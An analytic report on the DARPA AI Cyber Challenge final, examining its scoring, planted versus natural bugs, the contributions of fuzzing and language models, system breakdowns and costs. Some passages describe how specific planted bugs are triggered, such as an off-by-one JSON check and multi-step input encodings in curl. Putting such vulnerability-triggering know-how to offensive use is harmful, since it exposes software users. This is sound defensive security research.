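# What the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge shows about AI cyber capability, and what it does not

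## What did the final test, and what do its headline numbers count?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition to build programs that find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. DARPA calls the competing programs cyber reasoning systems. Every finalist's system combined older security tools with language models, which are AI models trained on text and code.

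DARPA held the contest to help secure open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. Financial systems, utilities and hospitals all run on it. In DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, describes current ways of finding and fixing flaws in this software as slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce, while attackers also have AI.

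Nearly 40 systems took part in a semifinal in August 2024, according to DARPA (2024), and seven teams went on to the final. The fullest analysis of that final is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the organisers' database. Its authors include members of three finalist teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition. By their count, the seven systems ran unattended for 142.7 hours in the summer of 2025 and received 53 challenges, five of which carried no points. The other 48 came from 24 open-source projects and contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers had planted nearly all of these vulnerabilities themselves.

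### One challenge from start to finish

A challenge began when the competition's server sent each system the source code of a real project, which the organisers had usually altered, along with tools for building it and a deadline. Each challenge was either a full scan or a delta scan. In a full scan, the system had to search the whole code base. In a delta scan, it also received a code change, and only bugs that the change introduced or exposed could score. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes the winning team's repair software, gives the time limits as twelve hours for a full scan and six for a delta scan.

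One of the full scans used shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy of about 19,000 lines of C. It had five planted bugs, all in one function that reads JSON, a common text format for data. In one of them, when the function reaches a "t", it should check that at least four characters remain, enough for the word "true", but it checks for only three. An input that ends after "tru" therefore makes the program read one byte past the memory it should read.

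A slip like that can go unnoticed for years in normal use, but two tools help expose it. A harness is a small program that feeds test data into one part of a larger program. A sanitizer is a checker, built into a test version of the software, that makes the program crash when it detects a hidden error. With both, a system can fuzz the program, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see which make it fail. It can also have a language model read the code and directly write an input that triggers the error. The organisers supplied the harnesses in the format used by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects.

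A system claimed a discovery by submitting a proof of vulnerability, which consisted of an input and the name of the harness through which it caused the failure. The organisers reran the input and counted the discovery if the failure recurred reliably and the fault lay in the project's code rather than only in the harness. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a contest vulnerability as one that "enables a harness-reachable crash". Systems did not have to show that an attacker could exploit the crash, so the discovery figures count reproducible failures rather than working attacks.

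The next step was the patch, a file listing the lines to change. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, is a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. Its system corrected the 3 to a 4, and in the same patch it corrected the same miscount for the words "false" and "null", two planted bugs for which it had no proof. The rules allowed this. The organisers applied each patch, rebuilt the program and ran its functional tests. After the deadline they also tested the patch against every known proof for that bug, including those from rival teams and from the people who wrote the challenge, so a repair that stopped only one crashing input would fail.

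People then reviewed the patches, because a patch can pass all of this and still be bad. DARPA gives the example of a program that releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash but ruin the program. The organisers wanted a semantically correct patch, one that removes the cause of the bug and keeps the program's intended behaviour.

Systems could earn a little more in two other ways. The organisers sent out 13 reports like those that automatic code checkers produce (in a format called SARIF), eight true and five false, and asked systems to judge each one. A system could also submit a "bundle", a statement that particular proofs, patches or reports concerned the same bug.

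### The points

A proof earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, a correct verdict on a report up to 1, and a correct bundle up to 7. A wrong bundle cost points. The value of proofs, patches and verdicts fell steadily over the time allowed, to half at the deadline. The total for each challenge was then multiplied by an accuracy factor,

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the system's submissions on that challenge that were correct.

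Suppose a system submits a good proof and a good patch halfway through a challenge and pairs them correctly. It gets 1.5 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch, and half their sum, 3, for the pairing, for a total of 9. If it also submitted one useless patch, three of its four submissions were right, so r is 0.75 and it keeps 99.6% of the 9 points. The penalty stays small until most submissions are wrong, reaching 13% at r = 0.4.

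The final score is a poor measure of how many bugs a system found. Only about 80 of Team Atlanta's 392.8 points came from proving vulnerabilities. The university team 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many vulnerabilities as Team Atlanta but finished sixth with 105 points, because only three of its patches counted.

### From 70 planted bugs to 63

The best-known results count planted bugs. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, at the DEF CON hacker conference on 8 August 2025, DARPA programme manager Andrew Carney reported that the systems had found 54 of 70 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later corrected the total to 63, citing only "further review" by the competition administrator in an editor's note. The correction raised the rates to 86% and 68%, although the numbers of bugs found and patched did not change. Kim and colleagues were still using the old total of 70 in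 2026.

The corrected announcement also has a slip in its wording. DARPA writes that the teams patched "68% of the vulnerabilities identified". But 43 is 68% of all 63 planted bugs. Of the 54 that the systems identified, 43 is 80%. Both percentages are useful, the first for how much of the planted damage got repaired and the second for how often a discovery led to a repair, and the published sentence attaches the number for one to the description of the other. (The same announcement refers to the final's "63 challenges", where it means 63 planted bugs.)

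### Seven systems added together

The total of 54 includes every planted bug that at least one of the seven systems proved, and no single system came close to that number. The table shows how many vulnerabilities each system proved and how many of its patches counted. These counts are calculated from the submission totals and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues publish, and they also include bugs that were already in the real software.

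| Team | Final score | Vulnerabilities proved | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 |

Kim and colleagues print the figures for Trail of Bits and Theori the other way round. The scoreboard that Carney showed suggests that they swapped the two rows by mistake. Theori earned 58.12 points for proofs, and each proof was worth at most 2 points, so it must have had at least 30 proofs, not the 28 that Kim and colleagues list.

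Team Atlanta's 43 proofs and the 43 planted bugs that all the teams together patched are separate counts that happen to match. Not all of Team Atlanta's proofs concerned planted bugs. Using their own logs, some of which they had lost, Kim and colleagues traced the team's proofs to 33 planted bugs and found that its correct patches repaired 29. That is 52% found and 46% repaired, compared with 86% and 68% for the seven systems together. The 33 may be a little low because of the missing logs, and 42-b3yond-6ug, with 41 proofs, could have matched or beaten Team Atlanta on planted bugs alone. But no single system could have found more than 68% of the planted bugs, the share Team Atlanta would have reached if all 43 of its proofs had concerned planted ones.

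Which figure to use depends on the question. The combined total might suit somebody who could run and pay for all seven systems. Roughly half of the planted bugs is a better estimate of what one autonomous system managed in the summer of 2025, though part of the shortfall comes from systems that broke down.

### The comparison with the semifinal

DARPA compares the final with the semifinal a year earlier, when the systems found 22 of 59 planted bugs (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The share of planted bugs that were patched rose by a factor of about 2.7 between the two rounds, mostly because the systems found a larger share of the bugs (a factor of 2.3). The share of found bugs that they patched rose by a factor of only 1.2, from 15 of 22 (68%) to 43 of 54 (80%).

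It is much harder to tell how much of the rise came from progress in AI, because almost everything else changed as well. The semifinal used five projects: Jenkins, Nginx, SQLite3, Apache Tika and the Linux kernel. For the final, the organisers dropped the kernel, in which only one team had found anything, according to *Two-year Recap* by lkmidas, a member of that team (42-b3yond-6ug). The semifinal challenges were whole code bases, whereas 30 of the final's 63 bugs were in delta scans, where a system could tell from the code change roughly where to look. The rules also became more lenient. A crash no longer had to come from a sanitizer, and a team could earn points for a patch without first proving the bug itself.

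Systems also had more time and money in the final. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) gives the semifinal limits as four hours and $100 of language-model use per challenge. In the final, each team had $50,000 for language models, or more than $900 per challenge. The models were also newer. Carney lists each team's three most-used models, and of these only GPT-4o and its smaller version existed at the time of the semifinal.

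Teams also had more chance to practice for the final. The semifinal was a single official run, and each project needed its own engineering work. The final used one standard format and followed three unscored rehearsals. These differences probably mattered a good deal. According to lkmidas, the team's semifinal system scored nothing on some challenges because errors in building the software stopped it before it could look for bugs. Fixing such errors raises the discovery rate without improving a system's ability to reason about code.

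Some of the changes made a high score harder to reach in the final. The semifinal figure combined the finds of nearly 40 systems, while the final figure combined those of only seven, and the final had far more projects to handle. The improvement over the year was surely real, but it came from the models, the engineering, the budgets and the friendlier format together, and no one can tell from the two percentages how much was due to the models.

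DARPA says the competitors showed that autonomous systems using AI can secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, at a fraction of the cost of traditional methods. It expects the technology, which the teams had to release as open source, to give defenders an advantage in speed and scale. DARPA does not credit language models alone, and Carney is more specific about the cause in the same announcement. He calls good patching a crucial accomplishment that "demonstrates the value of combining AI with other cyber defense ..."

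## How well do the planted bugs represent those that occur naturally?

The 86% discovery rate from the final was measured on bugs that the organisers selected and mostly wrote. It applies to other software only as far as those bugs resemble the ones programmers introduce by accident.

In the rules, DARPA promised planted bugs "designed to mimic real-world issues". According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wrote most of them by hand, taking ideas from flaws previously found in real software. A few of the 63 bugs were genuine flaws that were discovered while the organisers were preparing the challenges, and the organisers counted them with the rest.

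Using new bugs avoids most of the risk of contamination, in which a model reproduces an answer from its training data instead of working it out. Language models learn from public code, and the public record of an old vulnerability often includes the faulty lines, an explanation and the repair. Undoing the fixes for old vulnerabilities would have been an easier way to get realistic bugs, but a model could have already seen the answers. New bugs are less realistic because someone has to invent each mistake, and the result depends on what that person wanted to test.

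The four bugs planted in systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux machines, vary widely in how closely they resemble natural ones. Two recreate old bugs from OSS-Fuzz's records in which the program frees the same memory twice, according to the organisers' published notes on the challenge, AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*. Another is in a small feature that the organisers added to the code for reading device rules. The new code tracks the start of a piece of text in two ways, which disagree if the input repeats a prefix. A programmer could easily make that mistake. The last is a backdoor inside a block of confusing code with no legitimate purpose, and the organisers call it "poorly obfuscated".

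Zhang and colleagues mention three planted backdoors, in systemd, curl and the Java library Commons Compress, that were labelled with a "flag" string and could be fixed just by deleting them. The label comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice programs to retrieve hidden text called a flag. Backdoors also occur in real software, but without such labels.

Other planted bugs look quite natural. AIxCC's *beard variant* describes a change to Mongoose, a networking library, that was meant to look like an ordinary contribution with a subtle error in it. When the program prints a number in scientific notation, the altered code gives the wrong buffer size to the function that turns the number into text, so the text can overrun the buffer. Six of the seven teams proved this bug, so in this case at least, looking natural did not make a bug hard to find.

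The organisers deliberately made all four systemd bugs easy to trigger by fuzzing, because they wanted to see whether a system could tell the bugs apart and repair the causes. Zhang and colleagues found the same intention in the notes for shadowsocks-libev and for Wireshark, a network traffic analyser. Those three projects held 21 of the 63 bugs. The same systems would have had a different discovery rate with a different mix of easy and hard bugs.

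The bugs were also concentrated in a few projects. Wireshark, curl and two Java libraries for reading documents, PDFBox and POI, had 34 of the 63, while seven of the 24 projects had none. Six of PDFBox's nine bugs shared a single harness and made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer had found an easy hang, it kept hitting it and could not reach the deeper bugs. A system that handled such a harness badly could miss several bugs at once, so the percentage reflects fewer than 63 independent tests.

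### The curl bugs

curl is a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to know how the organisers had altered his project and went through its five challenges. Stenberg (2025), in *AIxCC curl details*, describes six planted bugs. Three are in network protocols that the organisers made up, with names like "totallyfineprotocl". At a certain point the code for each of these writes to a null pointer, an address that is never valid, and the program crashes.

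The other three bugs are in features that at least resemble real ones. In one, the code copies a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking that it fits. In another, curl treats the username as formatting instructions during login for DICT, an old protocol for looking up words. In the last, code that prints a file's date fails on a leap second.

Stenberg found all of them "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools would catch them. He added that he had not looked much at the other projects, where the bugs might have been harder.

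None of the six bugs planted in curl was modelled on an old curl flaw. In AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3*, the organisers trace the made-up protocols to capture-the-flag puzzles and say the other three bugs are not replays of earlier ones. Curl is therefore an exception to the general account that most planted bugs drew on past flaws. A reader of Stenberg's post suggested that the organisers had wanted to avoid contamination. Stenberg thought that reasonable, but replied that they could have slightly altered a past vulnerability, which would have given more realistic flaws. His complaint is fair for curl but less fair for systemd, where the organisers did rework old bugs.

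He was right that the three null-pointer bugs are nearly the same flaw, but he judged their difficulty too hastily. The organisers had put increasingly difficult obstacles in front of them, and no system succeeded on two of the three.

To reach one of these two, a system had to send curl some data, then send the same data again, changed in the way curl changes it. In one step, curl XORs each byte with the number 0x78, which turns the letter A into the digit 9. In the next, it adds another number to each byte and shifts the bits two places to the left, and more steps follow. The organisers point out that a real server could do this easily, because it can run the same calculation when it needs to. In the contest, the harness took the whole input at the start, so the system had to predict every reply in advance.

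The other unsolved bug is the one the organisers rated "maniac" difficulty in AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned*. The system had to encrypt its input with AES, a standard cipher, using a key in the source code, and then convert the result to base64, a common text encoding. Zhang and colleagues think the systems failed on both bugs because a language model's small errors add up over several transformations, and they suggest having a tool check the work.

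Stenberg judged how easily someone could see these flaws, but the contest counted a flaw as discovered only if a system could trigger it. For example, no team triggered the XOR bug, but one team scored by patching it. The discovery rate therefore leaves out some bugs that systems noticed.

The organisers describe the 64-byte overflow as easy to trigger and understand, yet only three teams scored a proof in that challenge. Part of the reason may be that curl reaches the faulty code through function pointers, which make it harder for a reader to tell which function runs next. Some systems also broke down during the contest, so a missing proof is weak evidence that a bug was hard.

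The leap-second bug was meant to be difficult. AIxCC's *Dictionaries and leap seconds* explains that to trigger it, a system had to complete a file-transfer exchange and choose a date that falls exactly on a leap second, such as the one at the end of 2016. The bug appears only because the organisers added an odd line that switches curl to a rarely used time setting, and it is hard to imagine a programmer adding that line by accident. Still, at least one system seems to have triggered the bug, since Zhang and colleagues do not name it among those that no system could trigger.

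The organisers' website listed no vulnerabilities for the remaining curl challenge, and Stenberg wondered whether it was a trick question. AIxCC's *Towering Attitude* explains that the challenge was the real change from curl 8.13.0 to 8.14.0, with nothing planted. No team scored on it, and there may have been nothing to find.

Real changes like this one were much larger than the changes with planted bugs. Zhang and colleagues report that in the delta scans, changes with a planted bug had between 163 and 1,407 altered lines, while those without one had from about 3,200 to more than a million. A few hundred lines is a plausible size for a single contribution, so these tasks resemble reviewing a contribution before accepting it, but they are much less like checking a new release.

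### Which kinds of bug could count

Only bugs in C and Java could score, and only if they caused a crash through one of the organisers' harnesses. The five challenges without a harness carried no points. In ordinary work someone has to write the harness first, so the scored part of the final left out a step that maintainers sometimes have to do.

The final tested more than memory errors, despite the crash rule. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the 63 bugs covered 34 types in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Some were path traversal bugs, in which an input leads the program to a file outside the folder it should stay in. Others were command injection bugs, in which an input makes the program run an attacker's commands. Neither type normally crashes a program, but Java sanitizers raise an error when an input reaches a dangerous operation like these, and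 the organisers counted that error as a crash. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system alone proved bugs of 20 types, including injection flaws.

The final had no bugs in Python, JavaScript, Go or Rust. Competitors also did not have to build working attacks, which AI systems can now do. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes several against major browsers and operating systems. The final also left out flaws that give no crash signal. If a billing website shows one customer another customer's invoice, for example, nothing crashes. The program has broken a rule that its developers may never have written down, and a sanitizer cannot check it.

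Researchers call such flaws logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests how well language models find them. The test, as summarised in Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), used 21 known bugs from the database SQLite, the image library image-png, and the compression tools zstd and Brotli. For each bug, a model was given the code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 test inputs in each of three runs. A bug counted as found if one of the inputs produced different results in the unfixed and fixed versions.

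Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code as an agent, and eight by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. Fuzzing with the model's help found none. When the researchers told the model which rule the software was supposed to follow, code review found 20 bugs, informal proofs found all 21, and fuzzing found one. So the main difficulty was working out what the program should do.

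The researchers also gave the code-review task to other models without telling them the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out the month after the AIxCC results, found one bug. Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. This suggests the AIxCC systems would have had a lower discovery rate in 2025 if the organisers had included many logic bugs. It also means their omission is weak evidence of what AI cannot do in December 2026.

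The logic-bug test also has limits. It uses bugs that show up as a different output, which is easier to check than whether the right customer sees an invoice. The researchers also assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning, although with 1,000 tries per run some could have been lucky. Contamination was again possible because the bugs were already public, so the researchers checked for it by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. But Anthropic's models also found previously unknown logic bugs, which they could not have remembered from a published fix. These were in macOS, the Rust compiler, the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run in the kernel, and Caliptra, an open-source security design for chips.

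### The bugs nobody planted

The AIxCC systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted, which is the best reply to doubts about artificial bugs. All seven teams found at least one such flaw. The reported total varies by source.

On the day of the results, DARPA announced that the systems had found 18 naturally occurring bugs, six in C and 12 in Java, and produced 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later used the competition database to count 25 distinct bugs in ten projects, 12 of them patched. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports 27, the highest figure. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which was responsible for reporting the bugs to the projects. The Fund chose the security firm Ada Logics to check the bugs, and its engineers reproduced all 27.

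The three sources do not explain why their counts differ. The most likely reasons are that DARPA's count was early and that the later ones differed in what they counted as separate bugs. DARPA's correction of the planted total from 70 to 63 cannot explain the rise from 18 to 25, although both are changes of seven, because the correction left the number of planted bugs found unchanged. The best figure for the number of separate flaws is 25, and 27 is the number of reports that held up when engineers reran them.

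A reproducible crash is not necessarily a security problem. Woeste writes that projects do not regard some of the 27 as threats. For instance, the contest defined a vulnerability more broadly than POI's developers do. They tell users to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so they do not consider an input that merely causes an exception to be a security bug.

Other bugs had disappeared before the engineers got to them because the projects had changed the code. Woeste thinks this happened partly because teams had already given the projects their fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27, but the project had not fixed it. Woeste does not say how many bugs were in each group, so the number of new security flaws that maintainers accepted is unknown, though it must be lower than 27.

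Even so, these finds are good evidence of ability, because nobody designed the bugs as a test and a model could not have learned a previously unknown flaw from its published fix. Two of the projects Woeste lists as affected, healthcare-data-harmonization and HertzBeat, had no planted bugs, so the systems found flaws there without help from the organisers' changes.

The teams have since found many more. Woeste reports that the team behind FuzzingBrain has used its system to find 62 vulnerabilities in 26 other projects, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta found another 25 in 16 projects. The teams had time after the contest to improve their software and choose targets, so these results show what the technology can do more than how it performed in the final.

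We can't calculate a detection rate for the unplanted bugs. The organisers had 63 bugs on their list, so they could count the nine that every system missed, but nobody knows how many other flaws were in the code. The systems found 83% of those a harness could reach if there were 30, but only 5% if there were 500.

We can't safely assume that the systems would find 86% of natural bugs, as they did with the planted ones. Many of the projects had already been through OSS-Fuzz, which tends to remove the flaws that are easiest to trigger. But the organisers added some projects to OSS-Fuzz for the contest, and those could still have contained easy flaws. A fairer estimate would compare the systems' findings with the natural flaws that other people later found in the same versions of the code. DARPA mentions one C bug that a system and the project's maintainers found and fixed independently, but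 one match is far too few to calculate a rate.

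## How much was owed to language models, fuzzing, engineering and money?

Ordinary fuzzing without language models could probably have found a little over half of the planted bugs. Language models seem to account for most of the additional bugs the finalists found, mainly in Java, and they wrote the patches in all seven systems. But the teams' ranking depended heavily on whose system kept running for six days.

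### Two routes to a proof of vulnerability

A fuzzer starts with sample inputs, called seeds. It changes them at random and keeps any version that reaches a new part of the program, so that later changes can build on it. This works well until the program requires something that random changes rarely produce, such as a valid file header. Six of the seven teams therefore had a language model read the harness and create better seeds, usually by writing a short Python script that generated them. When the fuzzer got stuck, four teams also used a model to write an input meant to get past the obstacle.

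The other route is to have a model write the crashing input itself. The model reads the code, picks out suspected faults and tries to trigger each one. It usually works as an agent, meaning it can run tools, look at the results and try again. Zhang and colleagues found that five teams had built such agents.

All five passed their models' inputs to the fuzzers, including the failed ones, because a near miss may need only a byte or two changed. Three also gave their models information from the fuzzers, such as which parts of the program the fuzzer had reached. Theori (2025) reports that its fuzzer sometimes modified a model's failed input and crashed the program before the model could. It makes little sense to credit such a find to the model or the fuzzer alone.

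The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mostly on fuzzing. Its system, BugBuster, ran three kinds of fuzzer at scale and used language models mainly to write seeds, write patches and judge bug reports. lkmidas wrote that the team's mentor wanted stable, familiar methods and that its members did not expect a system led by language models to work well. After hearing the other teams describe their designs, lkmidas wrote that they had been "proven very wrong on this."

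Theori's system, RoboDuck, collects suspected bugs from language models that read the code and from Infer, a conventional code checker whose reports were wrong about 99.9% of the time in Theori's setup. A model then scores each report for about a tenth of a cent, and an agent examines only the top fifth, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, scoring costs about $10 and examining the top fifth costs about $1,000, compared with $5,000 to examine them all. Three models then try in parallel to write an input that triggers each remaining suspected bug.

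Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes one such attempt on the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, during a practice round. Infer had flagged a possible integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The agent wrote an input, but FreeRDP rejected it early. A second agent, which had a debugger, traced the rejection to a badly encoded protocol identifier and explained how to fix it. After 40 minutes and about $4.25 of model use, the first agent had a working proof. Theori had fuzzed the same program for many hours on many cores without hitting this bug.

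Theori picked this example because it went well. In other runs, its system found the same bug but rarely triggered it. The lead also came from Infer, which uses no language model, so even this success was only partly due to language models.

In the final, 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 vulnerabilities and spent $1,100 on language models, while Theori proved 34 and spent $11,500. The comparison isn't fair because Theori's system stalled partway through. The two teams also did well in different languages. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70% of its proof points in C, while Theori earned 58% of its proof points in Java, which had far fewer bugs.

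### What fuzzing could find alone

Zhang and colleagues later tested how many of the planted bugs a fuzzer could find without a language model. They ran it on each harness known to lead to a bug, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours and stopping early if it found every bug planted there. They did this three times and counted a bug as found if any run triggered it. The experiment used 8,906 CPU-hours.

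| | Planted bugs | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by finalists | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The finalists found 54 planted bugs in all. If 22 of those were beyond the fuzzer, the finalists found 32 of the 34 bugs that plain fuzzing could find, and all seven teams missed the other two. Those two and the seven in the last column are the nine bugs that no team proved. The two C bugs in that column are the curl bugs that required several transformations of the data.

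Ordinary fuzzing alone could have found about 59% of the bugs the finalists discovered. It could have found nearly four-fifths of the C bugs but at most 22% of the Java bugs, regardless of where the two missed bugs belong.

Java programs are harder to fuzz partly because they often expect highly structured input, such as XML. Many of the planted Java bugs also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The standard seeds for the Java projects were also poorer.

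Zhang and colleagues credit the 22 extra finds largely to language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain used little besides basic fuzzing and language models to find bugs, yet each found several that the experiment's fuzzer missed. Many of these bugs could be triggered only by input that met conditions a model can read in the code but a fuzzer has to meet by chance. One required data compressed with zlib, and others required text that matched a certain pattern or a PDF with an embedded form.

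Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, although delta scans had only 30 of the 63 planted bugs. The models' advantage therefore seems to have been greatest when the system started with a rough location for the bug. Two teams also had directed fuzzing, a conventional method that uses this information to steer the fuzzer towards chosen code, but it gave them no delta-scan bug that teams without it had missed.

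### How much the experiment can settle

The experiment was easier for the fuzzer than the contest would have been, because a finalist had to divide its effort among the scored projects' 301 harnesses without knowing which ones led to a bug. The fuzzer's total also includes bugs from Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd, where most of the 21 bugs were designed to be easy to fuzz. If it found all 21, it found only 13 of the other 42.

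However, the fuzzing experiment used very little computing power by the standards of the final. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Team Atlanta's plan to use about 1,500 cores for a 12-hour full scan and 3,000 for a six-hour delta scan. Either comes to about 18,000 core-hours for a single challenge, about twice the experiment's total. Some of that was for patching and other work, but a good deal was for finding bugs. Several teams had also collected seeds before the contest, and Team Atlanta had tools that calculate which input will make a program follow a given path. Some of the 22 extra finds could have come from advantages like these.

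More computing power would probably not have closed the gap in Java. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* tests a later system, Gondar, on 54 Java vulnerabilities. Gondar triggered 41 of them, while Jazzer, the standard Java fuzzer, triggered eight at a similar or higher cost. In a different configuration, Gondar triggered 37, but only 18 when the team removed the agent that turns a reached bug into a crash. This is good evidence that model-driven agents help with Java, but Gondar did not compete in the final.

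Nobody has done the same with the finalists' systems. Zhang and colleagues considered it too expensive because the systems are large, differ greatly from each other and use paid models heavily. Without such a test, the 32 bugs that fuzzing could reach can't be credited to fuzzing, because a model may have found some of them first. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams, estimates that All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain generated about 90% of its proofs directly with models.

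The 22 bugs are therefore a rough estimate of how many the finalists would have missed with only an ordinary fuzzer. The number that models helped to find could be much higher.

Members of Team Atlanta ran the experiment with a fuzzer from their own system, and they have an interest in showing that the finalists went beyond ordinary fuzzing. But they and their co-authors also estimate, against that interest, that plain fuzzing and a simple patch-writing agent would have been enough for a place in the top three if the system ran reliably.

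### When the systems broke

Few systems ran reliably. Trail of Bits stopped making much progress after the third of the contest's seven phases, and Theori after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues think a Wireshark challenge most likely triggered this. Its 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each once built, or nearly a terabyte in total, enough to fill a system's disks. Theori's system also seems to have kept working on finished challenges. The teams sent the organisers only part of their logs, so nobody can be sure of the cause.

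Lacrosse's failure is clearer. The machine that assigned work to all the others ran out of memory and never recovered. Before that, the system had submitted more than 1,200 proofs, all for the same bug.

42-b3yond-6ug found bugs throughout, but it lost most of its patch points because of an error in the code that submitted its patches. Its sixth place is therefore very weak evidence of how well its system could find bugs.

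Teams also lost points to smaller mismatches. One systemd bug crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that checked each input once discarded valid proofs. Another bug needed a particular sanitizer. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the bug correctly. In shadowsocks-libev, some systems treated five separate bugs as one because the crashes looked similar.

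Even the winner, Team Atlanta, had failures. Its system did nothing useful on the challenges from POI, which had seven planted bugs. The team also reports that the system skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, to avoid patching harnesses by mistake. Just before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names, which would have stopped the system from patching anything. The names in the final did not contain the word, but the team could not have known that in advance.

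Team Atlanta built three separate bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible, so that if one broke, the others could carry on. The team scored in all seven phases and gained much of its lead in the later ones, when several rivals were performing worse than their methods should have allowed.

Theori lost second place because of its strategy. It submitted many wrong patches and lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty. Trail of Bits lost only 0.6 points to the penalty and finished 8.7 points ahead of Theori.

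These failures make the individual scores a poor guide to what each method could do, since a low score might come from a weak method or from a full disk. The failures had much less effect on the combined total of 54 bugs, because another team usually found what a broken system missed. Of the 34 bugs that plain fuzzing could find, all seven teams missed only two.

### What the money bought

Each team could spend up to $50,000 on language models and $85,000 on cloud computing during the final. Together the teams spent about $356,000 of the $945,000 available, and 22% of that spending was on language models. The last column of the table shows each team's total spending, including on patching, divided by the number of vulnerabilities it proved.

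| Team | Final score | Cloud computing | Models | Total | Cost per vulnerability proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | $1,410 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | $940 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | $2,690 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | $2,060 |
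| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | $970 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher. Trail of Bits concluded that "LLMs are money well-spent", which may well be true, but seven teams are weak evidence for it. A system that breaks down stops both spending on models and scoring points, so failures alone would produce some of this pattern. Shellphish had also set its model budget incorrectly. 42-b3yond-6ug proved more vulnerabilities than any team except the winner, yet spent less on models than any team except Lacrosse.

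Similar caution applies to the low costs of Trail of Bits and Theori. Both systems stalled around the middle of the contest, which probably kept their bills down. If they had kept running, they would have found more bugs and spent more money, and nobody knows what their cost per bug would have been.

### The $152 figure

DARPA reports a much lower cost, averaging about $152 per "competition task". It compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Axios repeated the figure and called it "a sharp discount" on what security teams pay now.

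On the slide Carney showed, $152 is the cost of one "task success", meaning a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report, or a bundle. It is not the cost of finding or fixing a bug, because one bug could produce several successes for a single team, and more if other teams found it too.

The figure of $152 per success is also hard to reproduce. Carney put total spending at $359,000, slightly more than the sum of the team figures. At $152 each, that is about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 counted submissions of all four kinds, including wrong ones. Spread over those, the same spending is about $608 each. DARPA does not explain the difference. It may have counted duplicates, which the 590 leaves out. In that case, Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs of one bug could make up half of the successes.

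A better figure for the winner is about $2,400 for each vulnerability it proved. The teams together spent about $4,500 per distinct bug, counting the 54 planted ones and the 25 already in the software. That could still be cheap compared with expert labour, but bug bounties are a poor comparison because companies usually pay them for new flaws that they accept as security problems, and most of the contest's bugs were planted.

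These figures cover only the cost of running the systems during the final, not the year of work beforehand, for which each finalist received $2 million, according to Trail of Bits. Kim, Han and colleagues add that each team had $100,000 of cloud computing and $150,000 of model credit for development. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had about 15 people working full time. Language models also did some of the development work, including writing over 90% of the code for the system entered by the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain.

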